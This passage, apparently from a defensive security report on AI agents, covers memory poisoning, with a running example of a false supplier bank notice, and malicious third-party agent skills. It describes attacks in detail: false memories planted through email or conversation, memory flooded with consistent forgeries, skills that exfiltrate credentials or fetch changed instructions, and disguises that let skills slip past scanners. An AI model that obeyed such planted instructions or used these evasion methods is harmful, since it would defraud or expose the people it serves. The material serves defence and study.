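The writer's name alone would not reveal that the bank notice is false, because the intake agent did write that entry. The record also has to include where the claim came from and what the agent did to it before writing the entry.

| Field | Value for the false bank notice | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Intake agent | Identifies the agent to investigate if it starts to misbehave |
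| Original source | Email from outside the firm, with its message number | Lets software treat the claim as a stranger's |
| Session and time | The session in which the agent read the email | Lets an administrator find everything else from that session |
| Operation | A model extracted the claim from a longer text | Separates quotations from paraphrases |
| Parents | The email; no earlier entries | Connects later copies and summaries to their origin |
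| Confirmation | None | Shows who checked which exact value, and how |
| Expiry date | 30 days after storage | Forces a new check of facts that can change |
| Authentication code | Calculated from the text and all the fields above | Reveals any later alteration |

Ordinary software has to fill in these fields, because a model that has just read a hostile email may copy the origin stated in the email. The mail server has a record of how the message arrived.

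*MemLineage* (2026) describes a memory that cryptographically binds a trust label to each entry, keeps a history that auditors can check for tampering, and links each entry an agent writes to its source material. The links are needed because agents summarise, and *MemLineage* points out that the wording of a genuine summary doesn't show whether the original conversation was poisoned or honest.

When an agent summarises or merges entries, the new entry should take the label of the least trusted input and list every input as a parent. If the memory software merges a stranger's false account number with nineteen genuine notes about the supplier, the merged entry counts as a stranger's claim. The rule has to cover everything in the model's context, because nobody can reliably tell which inputs influenced a given sentence. Merging also changes the bytes, so the old authentication codes no longer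 match. The software has to calculate a new code for the merged entry and keep the parent entries with their original codes, so that the merged entry can still be traced to its sources.

Under this rule, labels can only get worse. After a few months of merging, most of the firm's memory might count as untrusted, including facts that the finance department typed in. The firm can slow this by never merging entries with different labels, and it can let an employee raise a label after confirming that the claim is true.

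Good records also help expose attackers who use several accounts. Such an attacker can word every entry differently, but the entries may still arrive together or share a writer. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks show up in metadata, while existing defences look only at content. Their defence first examines the metadata of a batch of entries.

### Deciding whether to store an entry

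The storage check can accept an entry, accept it with an "unverified" label, hold it until a person confirms it, or refuse it. For example, it can accept a remark that a supplier's office closes early on Fridays and label it "unverified", but it should hold a change to the supplier's bank account until a person confirms it.

Many products make this choice with a risk score. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) describes one from the security company Forcepoint. The score rises if the text contains phrases meant to shape future behaviour, such as "from now on", or introduces an unfamiliar web domain, contact or vendor. Banking details and payment instructions add more to the score, whatever their source. If a new entry contradicts an existing one, the software holds the new entry and asks the user. The false bank notice would probably raise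 the score and contradict the account on file, but the contradiction check can't catch a false notice about a new supplier with no account on file.

Trust scores need a threshold, which Sunil and colleagues found hard to set. In their tests, a strict threshold could block every entry, while a loose one let subtle attacks through. TechRadar adds that scoring makes poisoning harder but leaves the agent just as likely to trust whatever gets through.

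Confirmation works only if the person sees the exact claim and can check it against another source. An employee who gets a dozen requests a day to "save supplier update" will soon approve them without reading them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes PerMIT, a system in which a confirmation covers one exact value for use with one tool. If a clerk phones the supplier and confirms an account number for payments, that approval doesn't cover a different number in next week's email.

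An entry needs another check when it moves from one agent's private notes into shared memory, because agents without the context of the original task can then read it. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) places a gate at this point and also keeps a reputation score for each source agent, which it updates based on the results of that agent's work. Adding this system to PIGuard, a prompt-injection filter, raised the share of correct results under attack by 4.8 percentage points on one set of questions and 14.2 on another. Reputation scores would help the firm less, because its intake agent may do good work for years and still pass on a lie from a stranger.

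No storage check can catch everything, partly because some entries become harmful only when combined with a later task. For example, "Always prioritize urgent-looking emails" is reasonable advice but becomes harmful when a phishing email arrives. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which language-model detectors missed 66% of poisoned entries. *DriftGuard* (2026) mentions an attack called MemCollusion that divides the harm among several individually innocuous entries.

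### When blocking entries is worth more than doubting them

A firm with a limited budget may have to choose between a better check when entries are stored and a better check when they are used. Suppose, with invented odds, that a false entry has a 0.5 probability of getting into memory and, once there, a 0.2 probability of misleading an agent on each relevant task. An entry that gets in then has about a 99% chance of misleading an agent at least once in 20 such tasks, so the overall chance of harm is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8²⁰), or about 49%.

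Halving the storage probability to 0.25 lowers the chance of harm to about 25%. Halving the per-task probability to 0.1 lowers it only to about 44%, because the entry can still cause harm in any of 20 tasks.

The calculation assumes that once the entry is in memory, each task is independent and has the same odds. Real tasks may be closely related. If an entry fools the agent either every time or never, the chance of harm is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, and halving either number lowers it to 5%. The two improvements also help equally if there is only one relevant task.

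The calculation also assumes that the attacker makes only one attempt. Suppose instead that the attacker sends several messages, each with an independent chance of getting in, and that extra copies don't make the lie more convincing. With eight or more messages, halving the per-task odds is the better choice. With ten, the chance of harm is about 99% without either improvement, 93% with the better storage check and 88% with the better check at use. A storage check also misses entries already in memory when the firm installed it. Some checks at use can cut the odds by much more than half, such as a rule that the payment tool never accepts an account number from memory.

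### Comparing memories with one another

When an agent retrieves an entry, software can evaluate it using the current task and other relevant entries. Wei and colleagues built A-MemGuard on the idea that a poisoned entry leads an agent to reason differently than related legitimate entries do.

In the standard set-up, the agent retrieves four entries. For each entry on its own, the model works out how it would respond to the query and reduces this reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, for example from an invoice to a supplier to an account. Another language model call, the judge, reads all the chains, writes a consensus plan and compares each chain with it. The software then drops the entries whose chains disagree with the plan. If three entries lead to the supplier's old account and one leads to a new account, the software drops the one that leads to the new account before the agent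 sees it.

The software also saves the rejected chains in a separate store of "lessons". Before the agent acts, the software converts the agent's plan into a chain and searches for similar lessons. If it finds any, the agent has to reconsider. This is meant to keep the agent from using one mistake as a precedent for another.

Wei and colleagues tested the defence against AgentPoison on an agent that works with health records and one that answers general questions. The table gives the share of tests in which the attack changed the final result, and the accuracy on ordinary questions, before and after they added the defence. DPR and REALM are methods of searching the memory.

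| Model and search method | Health records: attack success | Health records: ordinary accuracy | General questions: attack success | General questions: ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% to 36% | 83% to 71% | 36% to 23% | 63% to 77% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% to 36% | 63% to 64% | 48% to 43% | 52% to 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% to 13% | 77% to 75% | 28% to 18% | 71% to 77% |
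| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% to 6% | 49% to 39% | 54% to 34% | 60% to 54% |

The paper's headline figure, a cut of more than 95% in attack success, applies mostly to the retrieval stage. On health records with GPT-4o-mini and DPR, success at that stage fell from 100% to 2%, but the attack still changed the final result 36% of the time. When attackers planted false memories through conversation, as in MINJA, the defense reduced their success rate from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama.

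The defence works better when the agent retrieves more memories. In one series of tests, the attack changed 42% of final results when the agent retrieved two entries and 4% when it retrieved eight. On the health records, the defence roughly doubled the text the models processed, from about 3,600 to 7,800 tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure usage). Wei and colleagues also tried comparing the chains by numerical distance and by clustering, which needed less computation, but found no threshold that kept both security and accuracy high.

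Other researchers have had worse results with this defense. *MAFIA* (2026) ran the defense's official code with GPT-5.4-mini on health records. The defense flagged 72% to 81% of the poisoned entries that the agent retrieved, but also 41% to 48% of the harmless ones. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) found that the defense cut attack success on MPBench, the benchmark by Dash and colleagues, only from 26.7% to 13.1%. In a test of long conversations without any attack, the defense lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 38.1%.

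The consensus check requires most entries to be honest, which Wei and colleagues state as an assumption. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that floods the memory with consistent forgeries until they become the consensus. When only one entry is retrieved, there is nothing to compare it with, and the adapted version in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check. The firm would face this with every new supplier. It would also have trouble whenever an established supplier really changed banks, because the true notice would be the outlier.

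### What SMSR certifies

Wei and colleagues tested their defence against particular attacks and offer no guarantee against others. Sharma (2026) derives a mathematical limit on how often an attack can succeed in *SMSR*. The system, Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval, combines an authentication code with random sampling.

A trusted program on the server uses a secret key to calculate a code for each entry from its text, session number and time. At retrieval, the software discards every entry without a valid code. In Sharma's tests, this reduced the success rate of malicious entries inserted directly into the database from 93–100% to zero. The method is called HMAC. Unlike with a digital signature, anyone who can check a code can also create one, so the key must never leave the server. Replacing the key invalidates every entry written under the old one.

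The code doesn't block the false bank notice, because the intake agent saved it in the normal way and the server authenticated it. The random sampling is meant to counter attackers who get false entries saved this way. The software retrieves the 20 authenticated entries closest to the query, draws five of them at random, and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times. A judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the software returns an answer with the most common label.

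Suppose one of the 20 entries is hostile. It appears in each draw with probability 5/20, or 25%. Malicious answers can win a majority only if the hostile entry appears in at least three of the five draws, which has a binomial probability of 10.4%. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the model gives the malicious answer every time it sees the hostile entry. In general, if *t* of *m* retrieved entries are hostile and each draw takes *k*, a draw contains at least one hostile entry with probability 1 − C(*m* − *t*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

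The guarantee weakens quickly as hostile entries accumulate. With 20 retrieved entries, the limit is 40.2% for two hostile entries and 68.4% for three. Lowering it to about 10% would require retrieving 39 entries for two hostile ones and 57 for three. Sharma proposes keeping the number of hostile entries low by limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates, but the certificate does not establish that these controls work.

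In 450 trials with 20 genuine entries and one planted one, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. With only ten genuine entries, it succeeded 37.8% of the time, below the calculated limit of 41.5%. Sharma also ran a more realistic test in which the attacker only talked to the agent and the agent wrote the false entry itself. Sampling reduced attack success from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The limit applies to a single answer, so the risk grows with repeated questions. If the payment agent asks about the supplier 20 times, with a fresh draw each time, a 10.4% limit allows an 89% chance of at least one malicious answer.

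Sampling filters out a lone true entry as often as a lone false one. If only one of the 20 entries contains the supplier's correct account number, that entry appears in most of the draws only 10.4% of the time, so the agent will usually answer that it doesn't know. The method therefore suits facts that many entries repeat. Sharma reports that accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%, a difference of one question in 20 if the study divided its 80 trials of such questions evenly among the four configurations. Each query also takes ten model calls instead of one.

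The judge is harder to reproduce outside the laboratory. Sharma fixed a correct and a malicious answer to every question in advance, but a firm has no such key. If a judge could recognise malicious answers, the vote would be unnecessary. A practical judge could instead group answers that make the same claim. It should not count identical wordings, because false answers tend to repeat one figure while honest ones vary. In one round of 15 tests, the attack succeeded 93% of the time when the vote counted wordings and 13% when it counted labels. The software should also return an answer only if more than half of the runs agree. Sharma's proof covers an outright majority, but the published procedure takes the most common of three labels, so two malicious answers out of five can tie for first place.

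The firm's system lets one agent write to another's memory. Sharma leaves such systems for future work, noting that the first agent's output would need its own authentication. The certificate also doesn't cover a stolen key, or a falsehood that honest users have repeated until it makes up half the retrieved entries.

A separate theorem in the paper supports the case for labels. It states that no fixed filter that looks only at an entry's content can guarantee protection, because an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant text with a false claim in it. (A filter that rejects everything is a trivial exception.)

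### Carrying labels through to the tool call

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and restricts where data with each label may go. For example, if the payment agent retrieves the false account number, which is labeled "outside email, unconfirmed", the software gives the whole session that label. When the model proposes a payment, a separate program blocks it because the label falls below the minimum that the payment tool requires. The program follows a fixed rule, so wording in the memory cannot change its decision.

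Blocking tools can stop an attack completely, but it can also prevent legitimate work. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested a policy that blocks every tool capable of sending data out of any session that has accessed the inbox. Attack success fell to 0% with every memory system and with both models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini. But the agent could no longer read an email and reply to it, and the combined usefulness score fell almost to zero in nearly every configuration. That score is a harmonic mean over seven kinds of task, so it collapses if even one kind becomes impossible. It therefore overstates the loss for an agent that never has to answer email, though the firm's intake agent must do so.

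Finer labels reduce the loss of useful information. A single memory may contain both a request from the user and an instruction from a stranger, and a system that rejects the whole memory loses the request. *SAFE-Mem* gives each sentence its own level of authority. It cut attack success on MPBench from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 49.8% to 6.2% with GPT-4o-mini. Recall of genuine information rose to about 86% with both models, higher than without a defence.

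The firm must also decide which outputs count as actions. According to *SAFE-Mem*, *MemLineage* guards sensitive actions but leaves the agent's answers almost as easy to corrupt as before. If the firm guarded only the payment tool, the research agent could still tell an employee that the supplier had moved its account, and the employee could make the transfer by hand. Answers based on unconfirmed entries should therefore show their source.

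The firm could let agents use unconfirmed entries to answer questions and write drafts, but not to supply an account number, mark an invoice as due or waive a check. The payment tool would take account numbers only from the supplier register, which agents cannot edit.

A monitor can look for attacks that the rules miss. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, found that where agents fetch addresses through a visible memory tool, an attack could succeed only if the agent called that tool before sending an email. A monitor can therefore treat this order of calls as a warning sign, but the sign would not appear in an agent such as Hermes, which loads its memory without calling a tool.

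### Testing the defence over time

A defence can look effective if the test ends too soon. A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The attacks, described in the Regina researcher's article in Stuff, covered chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoors that wait for a trigger, and slow drift. Evaluations that looked at one step at a time could miss the backdoors and slow drift until the effects appeared in later interactions. Some attacks made the agent's behaviour look more suspicious for a while, then less so, before they took effect. The article gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how often step-by-step checks fail.

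These findings imply a different kind of test from the usual one, in which an evaluator submits a hostile text and inspects the next reply:

1. Start from a copy of the firm's real memory, and target both an established supplier and a new one.
2. Plant false entries only through routes that an attacker would have, then stop interfering, as Yang and colleagues did in MemoryDojo. In some tests, spread the change over many small entries.
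3. Run ordinary tasks in separate sessions before the one that should trigger the attack, and vary the delay. *Trojan Hippo Bench* waited for 100 harmless sessions.
4. Connect the logs of different sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) observes that the planting looks like a normal write and the exploitation like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both.
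5. Run the same tasks from the same starting point without the planted entries and compare the decisions, since a gradual shift may be visible only in this comparison. To find the entry responsible, remove entries one at a time and repeat the task. *DriftGuard* has a similar aim in live systems, where it estimates how much each retrieved memory contributed to a change.
6. Keep going after suspicious behaviour subsides.
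7. Record the harmful actions, but also the genuine entries that the defence refused, the confirmations it requested and the extra model calls.

### Lost usefulness, and true sources of false statements

The main objection to strict gates is that they remove what makes memory useful. The figures for A-MemGuard give this some support, as does an older test of prompt injection defences, in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. *The Price of Safety* (2026), which cites that test, also notes that most papers on memory defences report attack success and at most one figure for usefulness, so a buyer usually can't tell how much a defence will reduce usefulness in normal operation.

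One reply is that a well-kept memory can be more useful than an unfiltered one. *MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, stores a verifier's judgement with each memory and uses it to decide what to keep, merge and retire. It beat the strongest earlier memory system in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on one set of web tasks. These results measure task completion rather than resistance to attack, but they are evidence against the idea that every check on memory makes an agent worse. The other reply is that some entries can be checked more strictly than others. The firm loses little by waiting a day to confirm a new bank account, though it would lose a great deal if it held every delivery note that long.

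A harder objection to answer is that a genuine source can supply a false statement. If criminals take over the supplier's real mailbox, the bank notice comes from the right address and every field in its provenance record is accurate. The same is true if the supplier's clerk mistypes the account number. Labels help here only if the firm limits what each source can establish. It might accept a supplier's email as enough evidence of a delivery date but never of a new bank account, and check a claim that goods have arrived against the warehouse's own records.

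Expiry dates limit how long an undetected error can last in shared memory. Habler, the Cisco researcher, recommends them in his interview with Help Net Security, along with explicit authorisation and the kind of oversight companies already give to passwords and system settings. An employee should still verify a change of bank account independently of the notice announcing it, by calling a number the firm had on file before the notice arrived, because whoever wrote the notice may also answer the number printed in it.

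## Checking, signing and pinning third-party skills

Checks on entries to shared memory don't stop a harmful skill, because the firm installs the skill itself and its agents read the text as instructions. Suppose the wholesaler wants its intake agent to read scanned invoices and finds a free skill for this in a public registry. The skill only has to open a file and return the text, which requires no internet access or passwords, but it will run with all of the intake agent's access. The firm should find out what the skill actually does before installing it, then make sure the agent keeps loading the version the firm examined.

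### How a harmful skill gets in

Attackers can attract users by copying a skill they already want. The security company AIR Security found a campaign that had been doing this since July 2026 and named it TrojanPony. According to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*, the attackers copied well-known skills for coding assistants, added words such as "improved" to the names and left most of the functions working. On Windows, the copies also installed a program that steals passwords. By 26 November, AIR Security had found the malware in 487 public code repositories. IT之家's *专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* adds that 413 of these were surviving copies of the malicious skills.

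Attackers can also make a skill look popular. Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 GitHub stars between them, and AIR Security suspects that the attackers inflated the number. Rankings by stars or downloads are therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe. The model chooses among installed skills by their descriptions, so a publisher can also use a broad description to get the agent to load a skill for barely related tasks.

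Checking the publisher's name helps against copies, but not if the attacker has taken over the publisher's account. Twenty of the TrojanPony repositories belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers had stolen, so anyone who looked up the developer would have found a real person with a genuine history.

A skill can also be harmless at first and become malicious later. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes Zenity Labs' research on attackers who cloned existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads, though the number of victims may be much lower, since an automated build server can install the same skill every time it runs. Li and colleagues describe what seems to be the same campaign, which ran throughout July 2026 and stole server login keys,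 cloud credentials and other access tokens from developers' computers and build servers.

Once installed, a harmful skill rarely has to break into anything, because it already has much more authority than its stated purpose requires. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called "email" that secretly sent the attacker a copy of every message, and one called "math-calculator" that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers ran live ransomware through a skill under a single approval that also covered reading and writing files, downloading code and opening network connections.

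Attackers often exploit this authority with plain instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security examined 542,207 software components, including skills, between July and October 2026. Among the skills it flagged, 44% contained instructions for the agent to send data out, but none ran code on installation or import, so a company that looks only for suspicious installers would have missed them all.

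### How common malicious skills are

Liu and colleagues provide the best-documented count of malicious skills. In January 2026, they collected 98,380 skills from two registries that index public code on GitHub. They searched the scripts and SKILL.md files for 14 suspicious patterns and also had a language model read the instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in a sealed container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic and changes to files. In these tests, 762 candidates did something suspicious. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 independently and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The registries removed all 157.

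A single actor, who impersonated well-known brands, had published 54.1% of the confirmed skills. The researchers found 632 separate security problems in the 157 skills, 84.2% of them in the text of SKILL.md and 8.5% in executable code.

The paper acknowledges that the 157 are a minimum. Liu and colleagues reviewed a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were real attacks that needed several sessions to take effect. If the rest were similar, the tests missed about 78 more. Another 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers that did not activate during the 60-second test. If all of those were malicious, the overall share would be about 4%, but some may have been harmless code that the test never reached. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that Liu and colleagues also never ran the 94,093 skills that their first search had not selected. It instead runs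 a sample chosen without any prior sign of risk.

Counts for OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, are much higher because of ClawHavoc, the early-2026 campaign behind the figure of 1,184 compromised skills. On 2 February 2026, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, many looked clean but contained instructions for the agent to download and run something else, and a single account had uploaded more than 300. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the instructions presented the download as something the user had to install first. The download was a program that stole browser passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

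*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) lists several of the ClawHavoc counts together, and *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites another from Cisco. The table also includes two broader counts, one from Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* and one from the antivirus company ESET, as reported in Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026).

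| Who counted, and when | Where | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | Two registries indexing GitHub | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| ESET, May 2026 | Skills it had scanned | Over 3,000 of nearly 900,000 | About 0.3% |
| Snyk, early 2026 | Major marketplaces | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Koi Security, early February 2026 | ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi Security, mid-February 2026 | ClawHub | 824 of more than 10,700 | Under 7.7% |
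| Cisco, March 2026 | ClawHub | Over 800 | Roughly 20% |
| Antiy CERT | ClawHub's historical repository | 1,184 packages | Not given |

The ClawHavoc counts differ partly because researchers counted on different dates, and Antiy included packages from the marketplace's history. Koi's 341 also includes six skills from outside the campaign. Cisco's share is harder to explain, because 800 skills would be a fifth of ClawHub only if it had about 4,000 skills, and Koi counted more than 10,700 there by mid-February. A fifth is therefore better treated as a bad case than a typical one.

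Later counts show the problem has continued. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that Acronis, a security company, identified more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills posing as utilities. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) drew on 35,878 submitted skills. A collection of submissions can reveal how malicious skills hide instructions, but its share of malicious skills may not match that of any registry.

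ESET's figures also show how much the percentage of malicious skills depends on the collection scanned. Between March and May 2026, the number of malicious skills ESET knew of rose from about 600 to over 3,000, but their share of all the skills it had scanned fell from about 1% to 0.3% because that total rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000.

### Reading a skill compared with running it

A scanner examines a skill before anyone installs it. Some search the skill's files for known patterns, some have a language model read them, and many do both. ClawHub introduced scanning after ClawHavoc. According to PCQuest's *AI agent skills are quietly becoming a major security risk*, ClawHub hashes each uploaded skill and looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If there is no verdict, VirusTotal scans the package. ClawHub then approves the skill, adds a warning label or blocks the download. It rescans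 active skills every day.

This screening still lets some malicious skills through. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. One of the TrojanPony skills was still on another registry, skills.sh, in late November and had passed three separate audits.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The researchers generated most of the malicious skills and kept only those that did harm when an agent ran them in a sandbox. The best scanner designed for skills achieved an F1 score of 88.6%, a measure that combines the share of malicious skills a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The strongest tool caught 98.4% of the skills with malicious code but did much worse on those with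 hostile instructions. Tools made for other purposes performed poorly, and one raised false alarms on 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

The choice of test skills can change which tool seems best. Guo and colleagues also collected 703 malicious skills from the wild, 81% of which came from two accounts. When they scored the tools on these alone, VirusTotal moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. A buyer who sees a high detection rate on "real malware" should therefore ask how many separate campaigns the sample contains.

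Ou and colleagues built SkillLite for firms that can't send a skill's code to an outside company for analysis. It uses a small language model on the firm's own computers to work out from SKILL.md what the skill should need, collect signs of what the files actually do, and compare the two. For the invoice reader, file access would be normal but an internet connection would need explaining. SkillLite took 27 seconds per skill and had an F1 score of 90.5% on MalSkillBench, but only 80.7% on the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed in the wild.

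Attackers can also change their skills to evade scanners. Ji and colleagues disguised 1,613 real malicious skills without changing their behaviour and tested eight scanners on them. The more thorough kind of disguise got more than 90% of the skills past every scanner, and even the lighter kind cut the detection rate of the best pattern-based scanner from 99% to 10%. Scanners are vulnerable because they check how the files look and usually skip some of them, while the agent can act on everything in the package.

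A disguised skill still has to do something harmful to succeed. SkillDetonate, which Ji and colleagues propose, looks for harmful behavior by monitoring files, programs and network connections while an agent runs the skill in a sandbox. If the skill produces new instructions during the run, SkillDetonate captures them and passes them to the agent so that the test also covers later stages of an attack.

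Stolen data is harder to trace because it may pass through the language model, where ordinary monitoring tools can't follow it. SkillDetonate therefore adds markers to sensitive data as the agent reads it. If a marker from a password file later appears in an outgoing message, the skill has sent the password out, even if the model copied it along the way. The system also reconstructs how data moves between programs, in case one of them has changed the data's form.

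SkillDetonate detected 97% of 150 synthetic malicious skills and raised false alarms on 2% of harmless ones. It detected 87% of real malicious skills from MalSkillBench, and disguising them made little difference. The 87% figure is more relevant to a buyer, but it may mostly reflect one kind of attack, because skills from two accounts dominate the benchmark's real samples.

A sandbox run shows only what the skill did during that run. The dormant code that Liu and colleagues found could have waited longer than 60 seconds, and a skill that attacks only when it sees a payment would not attack in a test without one. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which combines scanning with sandbox runs, warns that one run without malicious behaviour is not enough to call a skill harmless. The result also depends on what the agent in the sandbox decides to attempt. If the agent refuses a harmful instruction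 from the skill, the test should still count that instruction against the skill, because a different agent might comply.

Scanning takes few enough resources to use on every skill in a registry, but sandbox runs give better evidence about disguised malicious skills. The firm installs few skills, so it can do both. It should run the invoice reader in a sandbox several times, using fake passwords and invoices that resemble the firm's own.

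### What an alarm means

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose someone runs SkillDetonate on all 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected, and it performs as it did on the synthetic skills. It would catch about 152 of the 157 known malicious skills (97%), but it would also flag about 1,964 of the other 98,223 (2%). Only about 7% of the 2,116 alarms would be true.

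If a share *p* of skills is malicious, the share of alarms that are true is 0.97*p* / (0.97*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)). The table shows this value for four of the published shares, along with the chance that a skill the detector has cleared is malicious.

| Share of skills that are malicious | Alarms that are true | Cleared skills that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 7% | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 1.9% | 49% | About 1 in 1,700 |
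| 7.7% | 80% | About 1 in 390 |
| 20% | 92% | About 1 in 130 |

In the first row, the detection rate has little effect on the share of alarms that are true, which falls only from 7.2% to 6.5% if detection drops from 97% to 87%. The false-alarm rate matters far more, but it would have to fall from 2% to about 0.16% for half the alarms to be true. The detection rate matters more for the skills that pass. If a fifth of the registry is malicious and the detector catches 87% of malicious skills, about 1 in every 31 skills it clears is malicious.

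Registries and their customers should respond to alarms differently. A registry with 98,380 skills can't remove the 2,116 that set off alarms when 93% of those alarms are false, so it needs people or a second test to check them. The firm is choosing one invoice reader and can probably find another, so it loses little by rejecting any skill that sets off an alarm, even if the alarm is probably false.

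The registry's average rate of malicious skills is also only a starting point for judging a particular skill. A week-old skill from an unknown account, named after a popular skill with "improved" added, is more likely to be malicious than average, so an alarm about it is more likely to be true and a clean result is less reassuring.

### Signing and pinning, step by step

A scan or a sandbox test applies to one version of a skill. Signing and pinning are ways to make sure the agent loads only that version.

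1. Hash the package. The hash has to cover every file, including scripts and reference data. If it covered only SKILL.md, someone could replace a script and the hash would stay the same.
2. Sign the hash. The publisher does this with a private key, which should be kept apart from the code repository. A hash printed on the download page is not enough, because an attacker who can replace the package there can probably replace the hash as well.
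3. Record the signature in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. The publisher can watch the log for signatures it never made, and customers can check that they received the same package as everyone else. Sigstore, a free service for open-source software, combines such a log with short-lived keys tied to the publisher's login, so the publisher has no permanent key to lose.
4. Pin the version. The firm writes the exact version number and hash into a file called a lockfile, and its software refuses anything else. Automatic updates are off.
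5. Verify at load time. Whenever an agent loads the skill, the software calculates the hash again, compares it with the lockfile and checks the signature. A check made only at installation would miss later changes to the installed files, including changes by the agent itself.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) describes a loader that runs seven checks before the agent reads any outside material, and rejects the skill if any of them fails. The loader reads the skill's manifest (a formal statement of what the skill needs), finds the signer on the operator's list of trusted signers, and verifies the signature. It then checks that the signer may approve material this sensitive, that the operator may use it, and that the signer may award the verification level the manifest claims. Finally, it registers the permissions the skill declares. The loader also rejects an older signed version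 once it has encountered a newer one, which stops an attacker from bringing back a version with a known flaw.

Few customers can expect the publisher to have done the first three steps. In February 2026, according to Bhardwaj, OpenClaw's marketplace let publishers list skills without a signature, review or statement of permissions. PCQuest reports that ClawHub later used hashes to find earlier scan results, but these hashes do not establish who made a package. Liu and colleagues found that the two registries they studied mainly index public repositories and do not enforce vetting. The firm should assume that a registry's skills are unsigned unless the registry documents a signing process that customers can check.

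The firm can still sign its own copy. It downloads the invoice reader, examines every file, signs the package with a company key and lets its agents load only packages with that signature. This signature is more useful to the firm than the publisher's because it records that someone at the firm examined these exact files. The firm has to protect the key, and no agent should be able to use it.

Pinning stops security fixes from arriving automatically, so someone has to read the changes in each new version, test it and sign it again. This is manageable for a skill of a few pages but takes much longer for one that depends on many other packages. The firm might decide that writing its own invoice reader is less work.

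### What a valid signature can miss

The table assumes that the firm has examined one version, signed and pinned it, and checks it every time an agent loads it.

| Event | Does the firm avoid the harm? |
|---|---|
| The publisher adds malicious code to a later version | Yes, until the firm approves that version |
| A thief takes over the publisher's repository | Yes, until the firm approves something the thief has published |
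| Someone changes the files on the firm's computer | Yes, the hash no longer matches |
| An employee picks a look-alike skill | Only if the examination reveals the problem |
| The skill was malicious from the first version | Only if the examination reveals the problem |
| The skill fetches instructions from a web address | No, the instructions can change while the skill stays the same |

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how the company AIR demonstrated the danger of fetched instructions in June 2026. AIR built a harmless-looking skill, got it into popular marketplaces and advertised it. After the skill passed every check, AIR replaced the content behind a link that the skill used. A pinned hash would not have revealed the switch, because the signed package contains the link but not the content behind it.

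Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the skill was harmless, passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and reached 26,000 agents by AIR's own count. AIR sells security products, so it has an interest in reporting a large number. Hoppe checked the demonstration against public GitHub records, including the review of the submitted skill, and separated what he could verify from what AIR had reported about itself. The attack would work the same way even if it had reached far fewer agents.

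The firm can prevent this kind of change by copying any linked instructions into the package before signing it, so that the hash covers them too. It should also block the skill's internet access, in case someone overlooked a link. A skill that reads scanned invoices has no obvious need to fetch instructions, so if it links to any, the simplest response is to choose a different skill.

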